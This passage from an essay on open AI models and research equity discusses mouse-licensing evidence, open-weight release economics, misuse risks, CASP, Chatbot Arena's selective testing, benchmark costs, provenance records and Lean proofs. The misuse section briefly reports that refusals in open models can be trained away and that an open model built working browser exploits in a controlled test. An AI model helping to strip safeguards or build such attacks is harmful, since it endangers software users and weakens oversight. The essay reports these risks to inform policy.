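Agreements between the National Institutes of Health and DuPont freed academics from these terms in July 1998 for Cre-lox mice and in July 1999 for Onco mice. The Jackson Laboratory began distributing Cre-lox mice and was already distributing Onco mice in defiance of DuPont.

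Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, collected 2,171 papers that had each introduced a new mouse between 1987 and 1998. The agreements covered the mice in 130 of them. The other papers, on Knock-out mice and on mice with natural mutations, served as the comparison. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations are a reasonable measure of use. The model for paper $j$ in year $t$ is roughly

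$$\text{expected citations}_{jt} = \exp(\gamma_j + \beta_t + \delta_a + \psi \cdot \text{Open}_{jt})$$

Here $\gamma_j$ captures the paper's overall popularity, $\beta_t$ the year, and $\delta_a$ the paper's age. $\text{Open}_{jt}$ is 1 if an agreement covers the mouse and has had time to affect publications, and 0 otherwise. Murray and colleagues estimated $\psi$ at 0.264, and since $e^{0.264}$ is about 1.30, the agreements raised citations by about 30%.

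The increase came mostly from new users. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 13%, too little to distinguish from chance. Citations from new institutions rose by 27%. The number of new keywords in the citing papers rose by 26%, so people were also using the mice for new purposes. The effect grew from 22% in the first few years to 43% later.

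It was also larger for Cre-lox mice (47%) than for Onco mice (27%), probably because Cre-lox mice had been much harder to get. Researchers willing to take the legal risk could already get Onco mice from Maine.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that agreements easing restrictions on engineered mice didn't reduce the creation of new ones. This counts against the common argument that nobody would make new tools without restrictions. Most of the new mice came from scientists with academic reasons to make them, though, so the finding is weaker evidence about companies that spend millions of dollars training a model.

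This is strong evidence that removing restrictions brings in newcomers, but a newcomer isn't necessarily poor: a senior Stanford professor who had never worked with a particular mouse counts as one. Murray and colleagues didn't sort institutions by wealth, so their study supports the claim about poor laboratories only together with others, such as the Landsat study, in which universities outside the top 50 gained more. The agreements also did more than change a licence, because the Jackson Laboratory bred and shipped the mice, much as the AlphaFold database delivers finished predictions.

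### Whether rich groups gain more from openness

One objection is that free model weights help rich groups most. A group with a large GPU cluster and three engineers can fine-tune the model on its private data and run a thousand copies at once, while a group with a laptop can't.

This objection is right about releases that consist only of weights, but it is much weaker for releases that come with a service. Researchers can look up a protein in a database without a GPU, and a sociologist can pay for a hosted open model with a credit card. The form of a release therefore matters greatly for inequality, and funders who want to help poor groups should pay for the database, notebook and user support as well as the model.

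If a model is closed, a rich group can usually buy it, hire somebody to copy it, or negotiate special terms, but a poor group can't do any of these. I expect the objection to hold up longest for fine-tuning, which takes data and skill that no website supplies, though agents that can write the training code may help there too.

### Companies that can stop releasing models

Most strong open models come from a small number of companies, most of them Chinese, and nothing obliges these companies to keep releasing them. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but according to Epoch AI's data, its Muse Spark model, from April 2026, is available only through the company's own interface. The same data show that Alibaba has published the weights of some of its Qwen models and kept others, including Qwen3-Max, on its servers.

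Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that the US government debated banning open models but decided against it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term outlook for open models depends more on economics than on ability. A company that gives its weights away has to earn the money for its next model elsewhere.

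If developers stopped releasing open models, laboratories could keep the ones they had, but these would soon be outdated. In Raschka's figures, the best score for a closed model rose from 323 to 368 in less than six months. An old model is fine for repeating a finished analysis exactly, but a two-year-old copy would be a poor substitute for a current model in new work.

Governments could train open models themselves, as the Swiss consortium did. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a strong open model from January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train. An H100 GPU can do about $10^{15}$ a second at best. If it averages 40% of that, the training would take about four million GPU hours, or 12 million dollars at 3 dollars an hour. A national programme could pay that, though no ordinary laboratory could. Failed runs, data and salaries would make the real cost several times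 higher, and newer models are larger. Still, the sum is small beside the billions that the EU has committed to supercomputers, so a public model a year or so behind the frontier looks affordable.

### Misuse

The most serious objection to open models concerns safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* explains that a company hosting a model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but can do none of this once the weights are public. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Even if a model does refuse, users can train the refusals away, and the company cannot take back the release.

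Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, another downloadable model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about 1,000 dollars each by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. AISI warns that the shrinking lag gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder. Although he advocates open models, Lambert (2026) reconsidered their cyber risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious software flaws in October.

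Open models can both help poor institutions and put them at risk. A small university benefits from having them cheaply, but it may have only one overworked person in charge of security, which would make it an easy target for attackers who use the same models.

Most specialised scientific models, such as AlphaFold 2 or a model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves, could be fully open at little risk, though models that design viruses are an exception. The case for holding back the weights is much stronger for the most capable general models, which can find security flaws in software. A delay of some months would give people time to fix those flaws. It would do little harm to most laboratories as long as they could use the model through a host in the meantime, but it would do more harm to groups that can't send their data to anyone else.

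## Shared benchmarks and records of how results were made

A little-known group with a good model has to convince other scientists that its results are sound. Scientists already place some trust in famous laboratories, and reviewers may rely on prestige even more now that anyone can write fluent prose. A little-known group can earn trust by scoring well on a shared benchmark. For work that no benchmark covers, a good record of how the group got its result lets readers check it themselves.

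### Hidden answers in protein prediction

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), the contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, began in 1994. The organisers' page, CASP (2026), describes the latest round. Experimenters who are about to solve a structure tell the organisers, who publish only its sequence. Anyone may register and send in predictions before the structure becomes public. Independent assessors, who can't compete in the category they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental results. Entrants who don't describe their method get no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference.

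A group from an unknown university can do well in CASP without impressing an editor, because the main scores come from software that compares the predicted structure with the measured one. The 2024 round included 110 groups from 22 countries (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

The contest can also show that an unfashionable method works. Most groups in 2024 built on AlphaFold, but the best results on antibodies bound to their targets came from kozakovvajda, an academic team that combined an older, physics-based method with a very large number of candidate structures. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team succeeded on more than 60% of these complexes. There were only eight, so this may not be a breakthrough. The team's leaders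 were also already well known, so the result doesn't show that an obscure group can win.

Keeping the answers hidden doesn't give every group the same computing power. Many of the best groups generate thousands of candidate structures for each protein and pick the most promising. In 2024, the organisers tried to offset this by giving everybody ready-made candidates, typically 8,040 per target. CASP couldn't afford the computing, so an outside team called MassiveFold did it, as *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* explains. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the shared candidates generally didn't improve accuracy, but helped some of the less successful groups.

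Large computers still seem to help. The Xinhua reporters 毛 and 杨 (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 round, including for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results, and the team tuned it for an exascale machine, which can do about a billion billion calculations a second. 毛 and 杨 don't say how much of that machine the team used, so it is unclear how well a group with four GPUs could have done with the same software. Publishing each entrant's GPU hours next to its score would help answer this.

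### Chatbot Arena and the companies that test most

Chatbot Arena was the best-known ranking of language models in 2025. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, so that a model with score $s_A$ beats one with score $s_B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. Many models are so close that a few points can move a model up or down several places.

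Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these votes and found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested any during those months.

Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the highest score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

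LMArena, which operates the site, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error on the identical copies overlap, and that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raises the best score by only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

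That estimate is plausible. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched models, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The highest score among 50 identical models would on average be 2.25 standard deviations too high, or about 14 points. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulation, but their figures contradict each other (about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, about 50 from 20 in another), and the size of the gain depends on how much they assumed the versions differ.

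But luck is only part of the advantage. If the true scores of a company's 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above the average, and new votes won't remove that lead. LMArena considers testing many versions a good thing because it helps companies find their best model. The rules allow a university group to do the same, but it can't if it can afford to train only one version.

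Singh and colleagues also found that companies got most of the data. Each vote shows a provider what people ask and which answers they like.

| Provider | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%, and that counting only the fully open ones is misleading. The two sides nearly agree, since 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6%. The concentration of data among a few companies matters more to poorer laboratories. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit laboratories such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, which had a little under 1%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because users prefer them. That is reasonable for a website,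 but it gives the leaders more data to improve with.

Arena data is probably useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's fine-tuning data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

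Most of these critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, because Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing, though the site listed only 47 as retired. It also promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. LMArena's first replies on Twitter disappointed Willison, as they didn't address the companies' freedom to hide their worse scores. Publishing every score would be a simpler remedy, and Singh and colleagues recommend it.

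### What it costs to take a test

Entering CASP is free, and so is voting in Chatbot Arena. Testing an AI agent is expensive, because the agent may take dozens of steps on each of several hundred tasks. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list what one pass through five software benchmarks cost in June 2026:

| Model | Commit0 (54 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWT-bench (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) | All five |
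|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | $297 | $810 | $935 | $641 | $2,747 |
| GPT-5.5 | $300 | $122 | $460 | $760 | $1,453 | $3,095 |
| Claude 5 | $674 | $1,305 | $735 | $715 | $2,270 | $5,699 |

Comparing all three models once on all five benchmarks costs 11,541 dollars, or 23% of the 50,000-dollar research budget in the earlier example. A group that builds its own agent has to retest it after every change, and twenty passes through SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.5 would cost 15,200 dollars.

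Benchmarks that use GPUs can be just as hard to afford. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes about 960 hours on an H100, and comparing it with the usual alternatives takes 3,840 hours. With four H100s, the first would take 10 days and the second 40. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that such costs have made independent testing too expensive for academics and have led to the creation of private testing firms.

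Small groups can spend less in several ways. EarlyEval stops an agent as soon as its behaviour makes success or failure nearly certain, for example when it keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error. On SWE-bench Verified this saved about 30% of the tokens and changed each agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. EarlyEval learns from the published runs of other agents, so it works best when richer groups share theirs. *FutureSim* (2026) ran its agents through subscriptions of about 220 dollars a month, and estimates that paying by the token could have cost ten times as much. That saving lasts only as long as companies sell subscriptions that cheaply.

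Leaderboards can also give credit for low cost. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific agents, reports the cost of each entry beside its score. It calculates every cost from one fixed price list, so a later price cut doesn't make a new entry look more efficient than an old one. Readers can then see when a group's agent scores slightly lower than another but costs a twentieth as much to run.

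### Problems without a benchmark

A successful benchmark attracts researchers to its subject because a method that beats a known score is easy to publish, while someone with a new question first has to persuade reviewers that it matters. Singh and colleagues warn that a leaderboard that measures the wrong thing can lead researchers towards less useful work. Poorer groups often lack the money and contacts to build a benchmark, so other people usually choose the questions. A group studying a fungus that attacks one region's bananas can work on somebody else's benchmark or study its own problem with no easy way to show that its results are good.

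Benchmark organisers can also steer researchers toward neglected subjects. CASP chose its 2026 categories to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning still fails, including on viral and parasite proteins, which have few known relatives for models to learn from. Benchmarks can also prompt companies to share private data. For CASP's 2024 round, the drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied more than 200 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules, which outsiders would normally never see.

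### What a record has to contain

Most research has no leaderboard, so readers have to judge a paper's findings from what it reports. Papers that use AI often leave out details that affect the result. A useful record has to show outsiders the inputs, the outputs and what the researchers discarded.

Take the historian with 50,000 scanned letters, and suppose she uses a model to find the ones that complain about bread prices. Her record might look like this (the details are invented):

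| The record states | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Complaints about bread prices tripled from 1846 to 1847 |
| Data | 50,000 scans, with the archive's catalogue numbers and a checksum for each file |
| Model | Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's programming interface, 1–2 December 2026 |
| Instructions | Version 7 of her prompt and all settings, saved as a text file |
| Code | The script that sent the letters, with version numbers for all software |
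| Output | All 50,000 answers exactly as the model gave them |
| Failed attempts | Versions 1 to 6 of the prompt, and why she dropped them |
| Human checks | She read 300 letters chosen at random and found 9 wrong labels |
| Who did what | She wrote the prompt, and a student checked the letters |
| Cost | $1,600 |
| Access | The archive shares the scans for free, but only Anthropic offers the model |

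A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if the file changes, so a reader can tell whether two people used the same scans. In a laboratory, the record would also need to include the instrument's raw measurements and settings.

The entry on failed attempts is easy to leave out. Seven prompts give seven slightly different counts of complaints, and a researcher who reports only the most striking count has done what Singh and colleagues accuse the companies of doing. In *First Proof submissions*, about its attempts at a set of mathematics research problems, OpenAI admits that some answers were "the best of a few attempts", selected by people. Reporting the number of attempts would be more useful.

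The model entry in a record can also be wrong. Fable 5.2 passes some biology questions to an older model, so a virologist who writes only "Fable 5.2" may be naming a model that didn't give the answer.

#### Standards for records

Computers can search and compare records if everybody writes them in the same form. PROV, which the web standards body W3C adopted in 2013, describes any result with three kinds of thing: entities (such as files), activities (such as an analysis) and agents (the people or software responsible). In simplified form, part of the historian's record would read:

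```
entity(letters)
entity(prompt_v7)
entity(labels)
activity(labelling)
agent(historian)
used(labelling, letters)
used(labelling, prompt_v7)
wasGeneratedBy(labels, labelling)
wasAssociatedWith(labelling, historian)
```

If the archive later finds that it scanned 2,000 letters twice, a program can follow these links and list every result that used them.

RO-Crate, short for Research Object Crate, is a standard for packaging data, code and results. The researcher puts them in one folder and adds a metadata file that describes each item, its author and its licence. The folder can also hold links to files that are too large or too sensitive to include. An RO-Crate can use terms from the PROV standard to record how one file was produced from another.

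### How records help poorer groups

Checking a result usually takes far fewer resources than producing it. If another historian reads 100 of the labelled letters, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the labels are wrong. The check takes a day or two, and she can then use all 50,000 labels to study her own question without paying for a model.

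The savings are larger in fields that need GPUs. In the brain-scan project described earlier, testing the trained models took less than a tenth of the computing. If a project like that publishes its models and test scripts, a group with four GPUs can check the main results in nine days instead of repeating 108 days of work. The chemists who disputed the A-Lab's claim to have made new materials did not need robots, because they could work from its published X-ray patterns alone.

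An entry on access also shows readers what they can't reproduce. A paper may report that a method finds good drug candidates without making clear that the method needs a company's private structures. A doctoral student in a poor department could lose a year finding that out.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Records work best in mathematics, where a computer can check the whole argument. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules. Other programs can check an exported proof independently, so nobody has to trust one copy of the software (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

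Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, applies the same rules whether a proof came from a Fields medallist, a student or a chatbot. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this eases a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. Strangers can divide up a large proof because Lean checks each person's part.

Some results don't even need Lean. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one point into another using polynomials. It holds that if a certain quantity, the Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the map has a polynomial inverse, so it can't send two points to the same place. Alpöge's map sends $(x, y, z)$ to

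$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the two points by hand. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, reports that Alpöge announced the result in a tweet, with links to an online calculator, and that other mathematicians had confirmed it within a day. Few mathematicians have the access to models and tools that Alpöge has at Anthropic, but any of them could check the counterexample.

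#### What the check leaves open

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had none. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covers the main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does.

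Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement as typed, but the statement itself can be wrong. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so if the author forgets to exclude it, the statement is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. That mistake is easy to spot, but a statement about more advanced mathematics may depend on thousands of lines of definitions, which someone has to read to check that the statement is right.

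Checking can also require expensive hardware. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog, to look at it. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are far smaller and can be checked on an ordinary computer.

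Lean also can't check who had an idea first. Vidmar (2026) reports in a newsletter, *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in OpenAI's checked proofs from the summer. A newsletter is weak evidence for that charge, but the problem is real, because a correct proof can still use people's ideas without crediting them. Little-known mathematicians probably have the most to lose, since fewer readers will recognise their work.

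Writing a formal proof used to take specialists months or years. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model check their own papers. This helps mathematicians who have no famous colleagues to vouch for them. This checking depends partly on Mathlib, Lean's free library of checked mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists warn that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

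### Rules on disclosing AI use

Journals and conferences ask for much less than a full record. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has since 2023 asked authors to disclose their use of AI in the cover letter and in the paper. It wants help with writing described in the acknowledgements and use in analysis or figures described in the methods, and it doesn't accept AI as an author. When the *Science* journals relaxed an earlier ban in November 2023, they asked for more, including the full prompt and the version of the tool. *Nature* wants authors to document their use of a language model in the methods section but exempts copy-editing.

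Machine-learning conferences have set different rules for disclosing the use of language models. NeurIPS 2025 required a description only if a language model was an important or unusual part of the method. ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use, and warned that it would reject papers that relied heavily on a language model without disclosing it.

Exempting copy-editing from disclosure rules helps researchers who write in a second language, since a reviewer who distrusts AI may hold the disclosure against them. But most of these rules exist to establish who is responsible for the text, so an author can comply by naming a model without saying how many attempts failed or whether other researchers can access the model.

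### Where records fall short

Keeping good records takes time, and small groups have less of it. Suppose setting up a system takes 100 hours a year and each paper takes another 10. A group that publishes 10 papers a year spends 20 hours on each, while one that publishes 2 spends 60. The large group may also have a data manager. Funders could reduce the burden by paying for software that builds the record automatically. Automatic recording is easier with AI agents, because their software can save every file, command and answer as it goes. The researcher then mainly has to keep the log and explain the choices.

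If a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat the run, even if the historian carefully recorded the version. Readers can still check her labels against the letters if she kept all the answers. With an open-weight model, she can also store a copy of the weights or point to a public one. This is a good reason to use a slightly weaker open model when the result will matter for years.

Someone who invents data can also invent a log to go with it, although a detailed log gives readers more chances to notice inconsistencies.

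Even an accurate and complete record doesn't give other laboratories the resources it lists. If the five drug companies that trained a shared model published a perfect account of it, a university chemist would learn which private structures and how many GPUs they used, but would still have neither. If every paper had an entry on access, though, funders could count which closed datasets and models come up most often and pay for public versions of those first.
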